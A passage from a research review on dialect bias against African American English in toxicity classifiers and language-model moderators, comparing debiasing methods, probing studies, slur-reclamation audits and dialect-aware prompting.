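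The method reduced the share of non-abusive AAE tweets wrongly called abusive from 20.9% to 17.7% on the Founta dataset. But on the Davidson dataset, the share of non-offensive AAE tweets wrongly called offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Overall accuracy fell on both, from 81.2% to 80.3% on Founta and from 91.9% to 90.7% on Davidson.

Xia and colleagues suspect that the Davidson test set was too small to show an improvement, since it had only 49 AAE tweets that the method could have corrected. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Davidson classifier also didn't improve on 20,000 AAE tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues, which Xia and colleagues assumed to be harmless. Adversarial training slightly raised the share classified as offensive, from 23.7% to 24.3%. On the same tweets, adversarial training with the Founta data lowered the share classified as abusive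 from 16.4% to 14.3%. The training data are a more likely cause, because almost every AAE tweet in the Davidson dataset has a toxic label.

Even the Founta result doesn't show the size of the gap, because the paper gives no false positive rate for other dialects. The classifier may have become less likely to flag text in any dialect.

Adversarial training can narrow the gap between dialects while making a classifier harsher on both groups. In *AAEBERT*, Okpala, Cheng and colleagues applied it to BERT and two related models on eight datasets, then compared average probabilities on AAE-aligned and white-aligned tweets. For BERT trained on the Davidson data, the ratio of the AAE average to the white-aligned average for "offensive" fell from 2.6 to 1.6, but both averages rose, from 35.7% to 49.8% for AAE tweets and from 13.9% to 31.6% for white-aligned tweets. BERT's average for AAE tweets rose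 in seven of the 14 classes tested. The Founta results were better, because the average for "abusive" on AAE tweets fell from 25.7% to 23.5%.

*Differential Tweetment* (2021) tested adversarial training and a method that resamples the training data. Bias against AAE fell in many cases, but the effects varied widely between datasets, as they did for Xia and colleagues. Developers therefore have to test a method on each new dataset.

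### When the labels depend on dialect

Hiding dialect completely would have a drastic effect. If the encoder's output were independent of dialect, so would be every decision based on it:

P(flagged | AAE) = P(flagged | other dialects)

Equal flagging rates are a stronger condition than equality of opportunity, which concerns only harmless posts. According to Halevy and colleagues, annotators of the Founta dataset labelled 84% of AAE tweets and 26% of other tweets toxic. If a classifier flagged 26% of both groups, at least 58% of all AAE tweets would go unflagged despite being labelled toxic. That would be an improvement if annotators had misread those tweets, but a serious failure if the tweets were abusive. In either case, overall accuracy would hardly change, because AAE tweets are about 1.4% of the dataset and leaving these ones unflagged would lower accuracy by less than one percentage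 point.

After adversarial training, the encoder still keeps much of the information about dialect. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, the adversary's accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. When they trained for longer, the toxicity classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, because the same words predict both dialect and the toxic label. This overlap may be why adversarial training helped Iftimie and Zinn only after they had balanced the labels.

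A milder approach penalises differences only among harmless posts. Halevy and colleagues tested one such method, MinDiff, which tries to bring the false positive rates of two groups closer. On the Founta data, the AAE false positive rate averaged only 8.2%, but the classifier missed an average of 52.6% of toxic AAE tweets. The miss rate had a standard deviation of 50 points across ten runs, so about half of the runs must have flagged almost nothing.

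Another, more basic objection to hiding dialect is that a reader sometimes needs it. The words that show whether "his ass" is a pronoun or a crude remark often also reveal the dialect. Garg and colleagues criticise methods for reducing racial bias for assuming that the same text deserves the same label whoever wrote it. That criticism applies mainly to reclaimed slurs, because the text alone may be enough to interpret "his ass" if the encoder has kept those clues.

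### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues explicitly use dialect to decide which classifier labels a post. A general BERT classifier runs first. If it flags a post, the dialect estimator scores the post for AAE, and any post that scores at least 0.6 goes to a specialised classifier, whose output is final. To build the specialised classifier, the team continued BERT's pretraining on tweets from the AAE-aligned collection, then fine-tuned the model on the AAE tweets in the toxicity datasets.

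The second classifier reviews only posts that the first has flagged, so it can remove flags but never add them. This can reduce false positives on AAE, but it can also cause the system to miss more abuse. For posts in other dialects, the system returns the general classifier's answer.

On the Founta data, the AAE false positive rate fell from 22.9% to 18.3%. But the test set had only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the drop amounts to less than one tweet per run. On Halevy and colleagues' four datasets combined, the rate fell from 30.0% to 27.7%, while the share of toxic AAE posts that the classifier missed rose from 0.8% to 1.6%.

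The trade-off was much worse when Halevy and colleagues trained the system to detect only hate speech. False positives on AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the system missed 79.5% of the AAE posts labelled hateful, up from 52.4%. They treat a higher miss rate on AAE as a possible sign that the model is unlearning the annotators' bias. That could be true of some posts, but a system that stopped protecting AAE speakers from abuse would also have a higher miss rate.

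The researchers partly checked this by reading the 17 AAE posts that the system misclassified in one run. Ten of them were labelled toxic, but the system had passed them. The researchers thought annotators had mislabelled five of these ten, including a nostalgic tweet about eating cottage cheese in the ghetto, and could not decide about two. The other three were toxic but not in AAE. One told Haitians to kill themselves, and another appeared to mock Black speech while complaining about a "colored reverend". The dialect estimator had scored these three between 0.6 and 0.8, so they went to the specialised classifier, which passed them.

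Those errors suggest that a racist can imitate AAE to exploit any system that is more lenient toward posts that look like AAE. Garg and colleagues similarly warn that people could set up fake accounts to imitate and defame a group, and that dialect detection can act as a proxy for race. A higher cut-off would have excluded the three toxic posts, but it would also have denied a second review to harmless posts with only a few AAE features.

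The specialised classifier did not fully solve the original problem either. It still flagged a harmless tweet about "bad ass" children riding bikes, probably because it was trained on the same annotators' labels as the general classifier.

### Selecting words that predict toxicity in every dialect

Invariant rationalization selects a few words from each post and hides the rest from the classifier. The selected words, called the "rationale", are meant to predict toxicity equally well in every dialect. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) applied this method to the version of the Founta data that Zhou and colleagues had used, in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*.

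The method trains three RoBERTa models together. A generator selects the words, and two predictors use them to judge toxicity. One predictor receives only the words, while the other also receives the post's dialect. With Lᵢ as the loss of the predictor that lacks the dialect and Lₑ as the loss of the one that has it, the generator minimises:

Lᵢ + L_reg + λ × max(0, Lᵢ − Lₑ)

L_reg encourages the generator to keep about a fifth of the words and to choose neighbouring ones. The last term penalises the generator whenever knowing the dialect improves the prediction. Suppose the generator keeps a word that annotators marked as toxic mostly in AAE posts. The predictor that is given the dialect can then predict toxicity better, so Lₑ falls below Lᵢ and the penalty applies. Chuang and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 10. Dropping the word removes it. After training, the system needs only the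 text of a post.

The AAE false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 14.0%. F1 fell from 91.7 to 91.0 on all tweets but from 95.9 to 93.1 on AAE tweets. Since false positives went down, the drop in F1 on AAE tweets must come from missed toxic tweets. Whatever the share of AAE tweets labelled toxic, the figures imply that the miss rate rose by roughly five to seven percentage points. For every harmless AAE tweet the method stopped flagging, it missed at least four more that annotators had labelled toxic. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but one of the missed tweets was about beating an ex, and the original classifier had caught it.

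A second version used groups of words, such as swear words and terms for minorities, instead of dialects. It raised the false positive rate for AAE to 19.6%, so reducing a classifier's reliance on listed words does not necessarily help AAE speakers.

The way Chuang and colleagues chose the final model may also have made their method look better. Among versions with acceptable F1 on development data, they picked the one with the fewest false positives, but they describe this rule only for the debiased models. If they chose the ordinary classifier differently, some of the three-point improvement could come from the selection rule. Xia and colleagues applied one rule to both of their models, so their comparison is fairer.

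### Training a model to recognise dialect as well

Multitask learning trains one encoder for several tasks at once. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) used it to add dialect information to the encoder, whereas adversarial training tries to remove it. They expected a model that recognised AAE to be better at distinguishing dialect from offence.

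The shared encoder was DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and each task had its own output layer. The six tasks were to detect offensiveness, intent to offend, lewdness, whether a post targets a group, whether its author belongs to that group, and whether the post is in AAE. Training rotated among the tasks, so each adjusted the encoder. To judge a new post, the model uses only the output for the task in question and needs no dialect label.

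The training data were about 45,000 posts from online communities. The table gives the results for offensiveness, averaged over five runs.

| Tasks in training | AAE false positives | Other false positives | Gap, in points | Offensive AAE posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 18.2 | 8.2% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 16.1 | 6.2% |
| Five tasks without dialect | 33.1% | 18.1% | 15.0 | 6.6% |
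| Five tasks and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 16.4 | 6.5% |

All three multitask versions reduced both false positives and missed abuse on AAE, which is unusual among these methods. But the best result came without the dialect task, and adding it to the other five tasks made the gap larger. The paper presents dialect modelling as an aid to fairness, but its results support this only for a model that would otherwise learn a single task. Asking annotators and models for more detail about a post seems to have helped more than the dialect task did. For example, a model trained only on offensiveness does not have to distinguish rude words from an intention to offend.

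The dialect labels are another weak point. Spliethöver and colleagues produced them with a classifier that, on a balanced test set, correctly labelled 74% of AAE tweets but also labelled 19% of other tweets as AAE. If a tenth of the 45,000 posts were really in AAE, only about 30% of the posts labelled AAE would be correctly labelled, and the measured gap would be weak evidence about the dialect.

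*Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) proposes a form of adversarial training that needs group labels for only a small part of the data. AAE speakers could realistically label that much by hand, and Garg and colleagues prefer human dialect labels to an estimator's.

### A separate threshold for AAE

The simplest change is to keep the same classifier but set a higher threshold for African American English (AAE), so that AAE and other text have the same false positive rate. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" by Hardt, Price and Srebro describes such group-specific thresholds.

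Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threshold of 0.7 flags 6% of harmless AAE posts and 2% of other harmless posts. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for AAE posts equalizes the false positive rates at 2%, but the classifier might then catch only 60% of abusive AAE posts, down from 80%. It would also still flag a harmless AAE sentence that scores 0.95.

An operator can set a separate threshold for AAE posts even with a closed commercial service, because the method requires only the classifier's scores. It also requires a dialect estimate for every new post, so it shares the ensemble's problems with imitation and with posts near the cut-off. Choosing the threshold takes a good sample of harmless AAE posts, which the Founta and Davidson test sets lack. Published tests of separate thresholds for AAE are hard to find, and the studies of the other methods in this section do not include one, so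 the case for separate thresholds rests on the general argument.

### Comparing the results

The table compares each method with the unmodified classifier from the same study. "Missed abuse" means posts in AAE that annotators had labelled toxic, offensive or hateful but the system did not flag.

| Method and data | Needed at decision time | AAE false positives | Gap, in points | Missed abuse in AAE |
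|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Founta (Xia and colleagues) | Post | 20.9% → 17.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Adversarial training, Davidson (Xia and colleagues) | Post | 38.3% → 42.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Second classifier, toxicity in four datasets (Halevy and colleagues) | Post and dialect estimate | 30.0% → 27.7% | 25.4 → 22.5 | 0.8% → 1.6% |
| Second classifier, hate speech in three datasets (Halevy and colleagues) | Post and dialect estimate | 3.5% → 0.8% | 1.1 → −1.3 | 52.4% → 79.5% |
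| Invariant rationalization, Founta (Chuang and colleagues) | Post | 16.9% → 14.0% | Not reported | Up by about 5 to 7 points (estimate) |
| Five tasks without dialect (Spliethöver and colleagues) | Post | 37.2% → 33.1% | 18.2 → 15.0 | 8.2% → 6.6% |
| Separate thresholds | Post and dialect estimate | No result | No result | Rises if the AAE threshold does |

Figures are only reasonably comparable within a row. The final false positive rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in their labels, test posts and definitions of AAE. Xia and colleagues used a score of 0.8 as the threshold for counting a tweet as AAE, and Halevy and colleagues used 0.6. Chuang and colleagues sorted every tweet into one of four dialects, and Spliethöver and colleagues trained their own dialect classifier. The results from *AAEBERT* are average probabilities on unlabelled tweets, not false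 positive rates.

These choices make a large difference even for unmodified classifiers. Those trained on versions of the Founta dataset had AAE false positive rates of 16.9%, 20.9% and 22.9% in the three studies that used it. That six-point spread is larger than the improvement from any method in the table.

Chuang and colleagues' method, invariant rationalization, can be compared more closely with filtering and relabelling, because they used the same data as Zhou and colleagues, although with a smaller version of RoBERTa. Its false positive rate for dialect was 14.0%, higher than the 13.7% that Zhou and colleagues reached by training on hard examples and the 12.7% they reached by relabelling. Chuang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method has lower false positive rates for dialect than earlier debiasing methods, but later in the paper they acknowledge Zhou and colleagues'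 better results and suggest combining the methods. That could make sense because relabelling corrects some of the labels that invariant rationalization takes as given.

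## Language models prompted as moderators

A platform does not need labelled tweets to use a language model as a moderator, so the moderator does not directly inherit the errors in the Davidson and Founta datasets. But the model still has to interpret AAE, and any link it has learned between the dialect and aggression can affect its answer.

### One post, two kinds of moderator

Suppose a forum bans posts that insult or demean somebody, and a user writes "I saw his ass yesterday". If the forum uses a general-purpose language model as a moderator, its software combines the policy, the post and instructions for answering into one prompt. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software finds the label in that answer and flags the post or leaves it up.

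With the baseline prompt in Chance and Chang's audit, the model writes a label, then the context in which the post uses a slur, then a brief explanation. Because the label comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. A human reviewer who reads "this insults a man" learns how the model justifies the flag, but not necessarily what caused it. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can affect the label.

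A model that returns only a label gives the operator no threshold to adjust. If there are two possible labels and the model always returns the more probable one, the threshold is effectively 50%.

ShieldGemma also works from a policy and a post, but it does not write an explanation. It calculates a raw score, z, for "Yes" and for "No" as the next token, and the software converts these into a probability that the post violates the policy:

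P(violation) = e^z(Yes) / [e^z(Yes) + e^z(No)]

In an invented example, "Yes" scores 1 point lower than "No" for the post "I saw him yesterday", which gives "Yes" a probability of 27%. Changing "him" to "his ass" raises the score for "Yes" by 1.5 points and its probability to 62%, so a threshold of 50% flags the post. The operator could avoid this flag by raising the threshold to 70%. LlamaGuard 3 offers less control because it returns a verdict without a score.

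Dialect can affect a moderation decision at several points, starting with the wording of the policy. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy lists racial slurs as an example of banned content but permits positive references to a protected group, so a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur could fall under either rule. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation has a category for content that promotes "harassing language towards any target", so what counts as harassing depends on the model.

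A model prompted as a moderator has to recognise that "his ass" can simply mean "him". Even if it does, it may associate the wording with hostility. Developers also fine-tune guard models on labelled examples. If annotators misread AAE, the guard model can learn the mistake, as a classifier would.

### What language models associate with AAE

The best-known evidence of such associations comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, describes how they applied the technique to text.

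The researchers put a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to a trait as the next word. For each trait, they compared:

P(trait | prompt with AAE text) and P(trait | prompt with SAE text)

One AAE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE counterpart begins "I am so happy". No prompt mentions race. If the model assigns "lazy" a higher probability after the AAE version, it associates the dialect with laziness. Hofmann and colleagues repeated this comparison with several prompts, using 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations and a second set of AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated meanings. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

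The five traits that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt instead named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A developer who checks a moderator for bias using only posts that mention Black people could therefore miss a bias against AAE.

The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. The researchers asked models to judge defendants from a single text in AAE or SAE. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for AAE and 62.1% for SAE. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases.

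None of these experiments tested moderation. They asked models what sort of person wrote a post, not whether the post broke a rule, and a model could attribute negative traits to the writer while correctly finding no violation. But these traits overlap with what moderators look for. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, and a model that associates AAE with being rude and aggressive may be more likely to label a harmless post that way.

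Grammar alone appears to trigger the associations. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features separately, including habitual *be*, copula absence, "ain't", "finna" and the spelling of *-ing* as *-in*. Each was significantly associated with negative stereotypes, although to different degrees. This is useful evidence that the dialect itself can matter, because studies of older classifiers found it hard to separate the effects of grammar from those of swearing.

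Larger models were better at predicting AAE text, which suggests they understood it better, but they also had stronger negative associations with it. These effects work against each other in moderation, because a larger model might be less likely to mistake "his ass" for an insult but more likely to judge the writer as aggressive.

Training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, had an uneven effect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the top traits rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the model saw only AAE text, the average did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

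### Problems with the paired tweets

Harvey and colleagues argue that the translated tweets are unsuitable for this kind of test. The crowd-workers who wrote the SAE versions were asked to expand abbreviations, correct punctuation, remove emoticons and replace the n-word, so the two versions differ in formality as well as dialect. The workers were also asked to keep other swear words, but they often removed them. Harvey and colleagues searched the dataset for common swear words and found more in the AAE tweet than in its translation in over 10% of pairs.

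A model could reasonably associate a tweet full of swearing with rudeness, so some of the measured prejudice may be a response to profanity. This is a strong reason to doubt the measured size of the gap, but a weaker reason to doubt that the gap exists. Most pairs had no difference in swearing, and swear words dropped in translation are unlikely to explain an effect of "finna" or copula absence. The unmatched tweets, which were not translated, gave similar results, although they may also differ in topic and profanity.

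*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used 260 of these pairs to test how language models make housing decisions, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used the same dataset to compare ratings of tweets shown separately with ratings of two versions shown together. Because both studies share a dataset with Hofmann and colleagues, agreement among their results would not rule out a problem with the tweets.

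### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, by Petter Törnberg, is the broadest recent test. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models from nine organisations about toxicity directly, instead of using the paired tweets. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

For the toxicity test, Törnberg took 20 short messages in SAE and made AAE versions by adding features from a list of nine, such as habitual *be*, negative concord and "gon'" for the future. The list includes no slurs or swear words. Törnberg asked each model to say yes or no when asked if a text was toxic, then subtracted the share of "yes" answers for SAE from the share for AAE.

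On average, models called 9.1 percentage points more of the messages toxic in AAE, or about two more of the 20. The difference for anger was larger, at 15.3 points, and was statistically significant in nine of the 19 models. Toxicity was still one of the smaller effects. The share of texts that models described as professional in tone was 77.4 points lower in AAE.

This result is the most direct evidence that newer models share the older classifiers' bias, but it doesn't measure a false positive rate. All 20 messages express confrontation or frustration, and a moderator might be right to flag some of them in either dialect. If a model flags two more messages in AAE, it could be misreading harmless complaints or treating borderline insults more strictly. The AAE versions may also exaggerate the effect, because Törnberg added dialect features wherever the grammar allowed and most people use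 them less often.

Batching could also have enlarged the gap. Törnberg gave the models texts in batches of ten, mixing the dialects at random. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that dialect bias grows when a model processes both varieties together, so a moderator that judges one post at a time might show a smaller difference.

Other recent work partly supports the earlier findings. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six models with publicly available weights favoured SAE over AAE even when the user was writing in AAE, and that syntax triggered this preference most strongly. However, this preference doesn't show that the models consider AAE toxic.

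The contrast between positive views of African Americans and negative views of AAE does not appear in every study. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same probing method to study training on human feedback, and every model it tested associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group. GPT-4's positive answers about African Americans may reflect how OpenAI trained it more than a general property of language models.

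### Decisions on reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested whether eight systems could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. They compared four guard models or moderation services (LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Omni-Moderation) with four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildLlama, a chatbot the paper calls WildChat), and used Perspective as an older baseline.

The 300 posts came from the corpus introduced in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. Without definitions in the prompt, none of the eight systems was more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed".

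The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement scores were between −0.10 and 0.30, where a negative score means agreement was worse than chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every score was negative. Llama 3 had the highest score on the n-word, at only 0.04.

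WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its 37% accuracy implies that it also flagged about 111 of the roughly 123 derogatory posts, so the dozen or so posts it didn't flag were all ones that annotators considered derogatory. Its flags would match the annotators' labels about 42% of the time by chance, so its kappa was roughly (0.37 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or −0.08.

LlamaGuard 3 made a similar but less extreme error. When it flagged a post, it nearly always chose the hate category, whether annotators had called the slur reclaimed or derogatory. A friendly use of the n-word does not fit that category's definition. Omni-Moderation gave many posts with reclaimed slurs high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores close to zero.

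The models' explanations offer a possible reason for their poor results on the n-word. When models called a use of the f-word reclaimed, they often mentioned LGBTQ people. For the n-word, they wrote about "communities" and "empowerment" but rarely named Black people unless the prompt mentioned the speaker's community. Chance and Chang suggest that the models have a richer vocabulary for describing how a slur hurts its target than for describing how a community uses it. Because the models wrote the explanations after the labels, the explanations are weak evidence of how the models decided.

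### How far the slur results apply

The kappa values compare annotators and systems less directly than they appear to. Annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur, but the baseline prompt did not give the general-purpose models this assumption. For "my n\*gga", an annotator who assumes a Black author could disagree with a model that has no information about the author, even if both interpret the phrase correctly.

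The mismatch is greater for the guard models. LlamaGuard 3 classifies whether a text is safe, and WildGuard classifies whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. Chance and Chang counted any flag as a verdict of "derogatory", but a guard model could detect that a slur is reclaimed and still flag it because it treats all slurs as unsafe. The reason makes little difference to the person whose post is removed, but it affects how a developer would fix the error. Chance and Chang caution that a poor result here does not mean these systems fail at the tasks they were built for.

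The paper is unclear about what Omni-Moderation returns. It says the service scores fixed categories, but also that the service produced labels and written explanations in response to the prompt. The scores are easier to interpret than the labels, so the label results deserve less weight.

With only 100 posts for each slur, a kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2. Most of the negative values for the n-word are therefore compatible with zero, and small differences between systems mean little. WildGuard's failure is much more certain because it flagged all of the approximately 177 reclaimed posts.

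The researchers also selected posts for the slurs they contained, so the corpus is not a sample of AAE in general. Nearly half of the posts came from DynaHate, a dataset whose contributors wrote text to fool hate-speech classifiers. The results cover an important part of AAE vocabulary, but an AAE speaker who never uses the n-word could have a very different experience.

All eight systems are also fairly old, and newer models may be better at using context. The general-purpose models include GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, labels improved for some systems and worsened for others.

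### Dialect in text-to-image safety systems

Another audit, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), tests the safety systems around text-to-image models with text that contains almost no slurs. A filter may block a prompt before the image model processes it, and a further guardrail may steer the model away from harmful content while it generates the picture.

The team used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,216 toxic prompts and 2,400 harmless ones into AAE and four other dialects. The results for AAE depended heavily on the stage and the system. "Over-censored" in the table means a guardrail made the image match a harmless request noticeably less well.

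| Stage | System | Measure | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| Text filter | NSFW-T | Toxic prompts flagged | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| Text filter | LatentGuard | Harmless prompts flagged | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Text filter | LatentGuard | Toxic prompts flagged | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| Text filter | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Harmless prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% |
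| Text filter | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Toxic prompts flagged | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Toxicity of images from toxic prompts, out of 100 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Guardrail acting on the text | PromptGuard | Harmless prompts over-censored | 20.2% | 43.6% |
| Guardrail acting on the image | Safe Latent Diffusion | Harmless prompts over-censored | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The image generator produced about equally toxic images for both dialects. The large gaps came from systems that process the text, which suggests that developers should look there first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the over-censorship measure is rough. A change in style or layout can make an image match its request less well even without censorship.

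NSFW-T is a small classifier from 2022, based on a compressed version of BERT. It scored a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it at 0.07 in SAE and 0.69 in AAE, with spellings such as "sittin'" and "da". The prompt contains no insult, slur or swear word, so dialect spelling and phrasing alone can push this classifier over its threshold.

To check whether NSFW-T was only reacting to unfamiliar text, the team added random typos to the SAE prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the AAE prompts did, as measured by a model that compares meanings. The typos barely changed the false positive rate, while AAE raised it by nearly 17 percentage points, so NSFW-T must have been reacting to something more specific than unusual spelling.

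OpenAI's endpoint had the opposite problem. It flagged only about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and two in AAE, but it missed about 69 more toxic prompts in AAE than in SAE. Typos alone accounted for more than a third of those additional misses. If this held on a forum, the endpoint would wrongly flag few posts by AAE speakers but would give them slightly less protection from abuse in their own dialect.

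The low false positive rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about false positives on social media. The harmless prompts were adapted from photo captions, and few captions contain anything like "his ass" or a friendly insult. GPT-5.4 also wrote all the AAE text, and no AAE speakers checked it. A separate model translated the prompts back into SAE with little change in toxicity or meaning, but that doesn't show that the AAE was natural.

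Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifier behind NSFW-T with different amounts of dialect text. When it was trained only on SAE, its false-positive rates differed between dialects by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts (roughly 40) were in other dialects, the gap fell below 0.2 points. The gap seems unlikely to close this easily on real posts. The same language model had translated the training and test prompts, so the classifier may have needed only to learn patterns in that model's translations.

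### What remains untested

A direct test would give a language-model moderator a written policy and AAE posts that AAE speakers have labeled harmless, then count how many it flags. No published study appears to have done this for a model released in 2026. The closest tests of the main systems each leave out something important.

| System | Closest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 20 messages in both dialects (Törnberg) | Harmless posts and a moderation policy |
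| LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard | Posts with reclaimed and derogatory slurs (Chance and Chang) | AAE posts without slurs |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Harmless and toxic image prompts in both dialects (Kim and colleagues) | Social media posts by AAE speakers |

Okpala and Cheng reported higher false positive rates on AAE for classifiers trained on language models' labels, so these rates are only indirect evidence about the language models themselves.

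Developers' own tests are not an obvious substitute for independent ones. OpenAI says in its *omni moderation information for developers* that specially selected training data reduced bias "to some degree". It also reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier model raised a measure of accuracy on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but this is an overall figure and does not show whether any gap between dialects changed.

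Audits by identity group leave the same question open. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five services, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI and a hosted version of Llama Guard, on text relating to nine identity groups. The services were more likely to wrongly suppress text about identity than other text. But this doesn't show how they treat dialect, since a post about Black people can be in SAE and most ordinary AAE posts are not about race.

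The missing test would need only about 400 harmless posts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 6%. The corpus in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* could supply some of them, since its annotators separately marked harmless tweets whose wording might look toxic.

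## Dialect-aware prompting

Operators usually can't change what a language model has learned about African American English (AAE), but they can change the prompt. Dialect-aware prompting adds information about dialect, speaker or community usage, in the hope that the model will stop flagging harmless AAE as abuse. In Sap and colleagues' priming experiment, similar information made human annotators less likely to label AAE tweets offensive, but its effect on language models has been less predictable.

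### Four kinds of instruction

This invented prompt combines four kinds of information about a post:

> You moderate a forum that bans posts that insult or demean someone. The post below may be in African American English. Its author is Black. In this dialect, "his ass" can simply mean "him". For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" is allowed, but "His ass is too stupid to read" is a violation. Answer "allowed" or "violation".
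>
> Post: "Tell his ass I said happy birthday."

Naming the dialect can help a model apply what it has already learned about AAE, such as the meaning of "his ass", to the post. It gives the model no new facts about AAE, and it can also trigger whatever the model associates with people who speak AAE.

Describing the speaker matters most for reclaimed slurs, because their meaning depends partly on who uses them. It should not change the verdict on the birthday message, which is harmless whoever wrote it. If adding "Its author is Black" does change that verdict, the model may be using race as a clue to the dialect, or it may be judging the author rather than the message.

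Defining an AAE expression in the prompt, as the community uses it, could help a model that has never learned that meaning. But no prompt can list every AAE expression, and usage changes. The definition may also lead a model to pass any post that contains the expression.

Worked examples show the model how to distinguish banned uses of a phrase from harmless ones. The sample prompt includes one of each for "his ass", because a model given only harmless examples might treat the phrase as always safe.

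These instructions don't involve role-playing. *Hate Personified* (2024) uses separate prompts to give the country or language a statement came from and to have the model imagine it is an annotator of a particular ethnicity. Role-playing looks less promising, since Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that demographic personas made models less confident in judging hate speech without improving their alignment with people.

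### Naming a dialect can invoke stereotypes

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, compared the effect of naming a dialect with that of using it. They presented ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with pairs of imaginary writers. In one version, the prompt described one person as writing in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Bavarian, but included no text by either. In the other, the model received an unlabeled passage in each variety. The passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, paired with standard German translations.

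The models then matched adjectives to the two writers or made decisions about them, such as which one should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. The tests covered six traits that Germans commonly associate with dialect speakers, including being uneducated, temperamental and friendly. Testing ten models on six traits gave 60 comparisons for each task.

Naming the dialect and using it had significantly different effects in 44 of the 60 adjective comparisons and 52 of the 60 decision comparisons. Where the effects differed significantly, naming produced more bias in 70% of the adjective comparisons (about 31) and 88% of the decision comparisons (about 46).

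This is good evidence that a dialect's name can trigger a stereotype by itself, but only indirect evidence about moderation. Bui and colleagues did not ask about toxicity, and a model can rate a writer as uneducated without flagging the post as abusive. The friendliness results are more relevant but mixed. Models more often linked dialect speakers with unfriendly adjectives, yet treated them as the friendlier writers when making decisions. A moderator would also receive the label and the post together, a combination the study did not test.

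Okpala and Cheng's study, covered earlier, is closer to moderation. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt widened the gap between AAE and SAE in the models' hate-speech labels. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced favourable traits when a prompt named African Americans and unfavourable ones when it contained AAE without naming them. "African American English" refers to both a group and a dialect, so its effect is hard to predict from either result. An operator worried about stereotypes could leave the name out and just explain that "his ass" can mean "him".

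### What definitions changed

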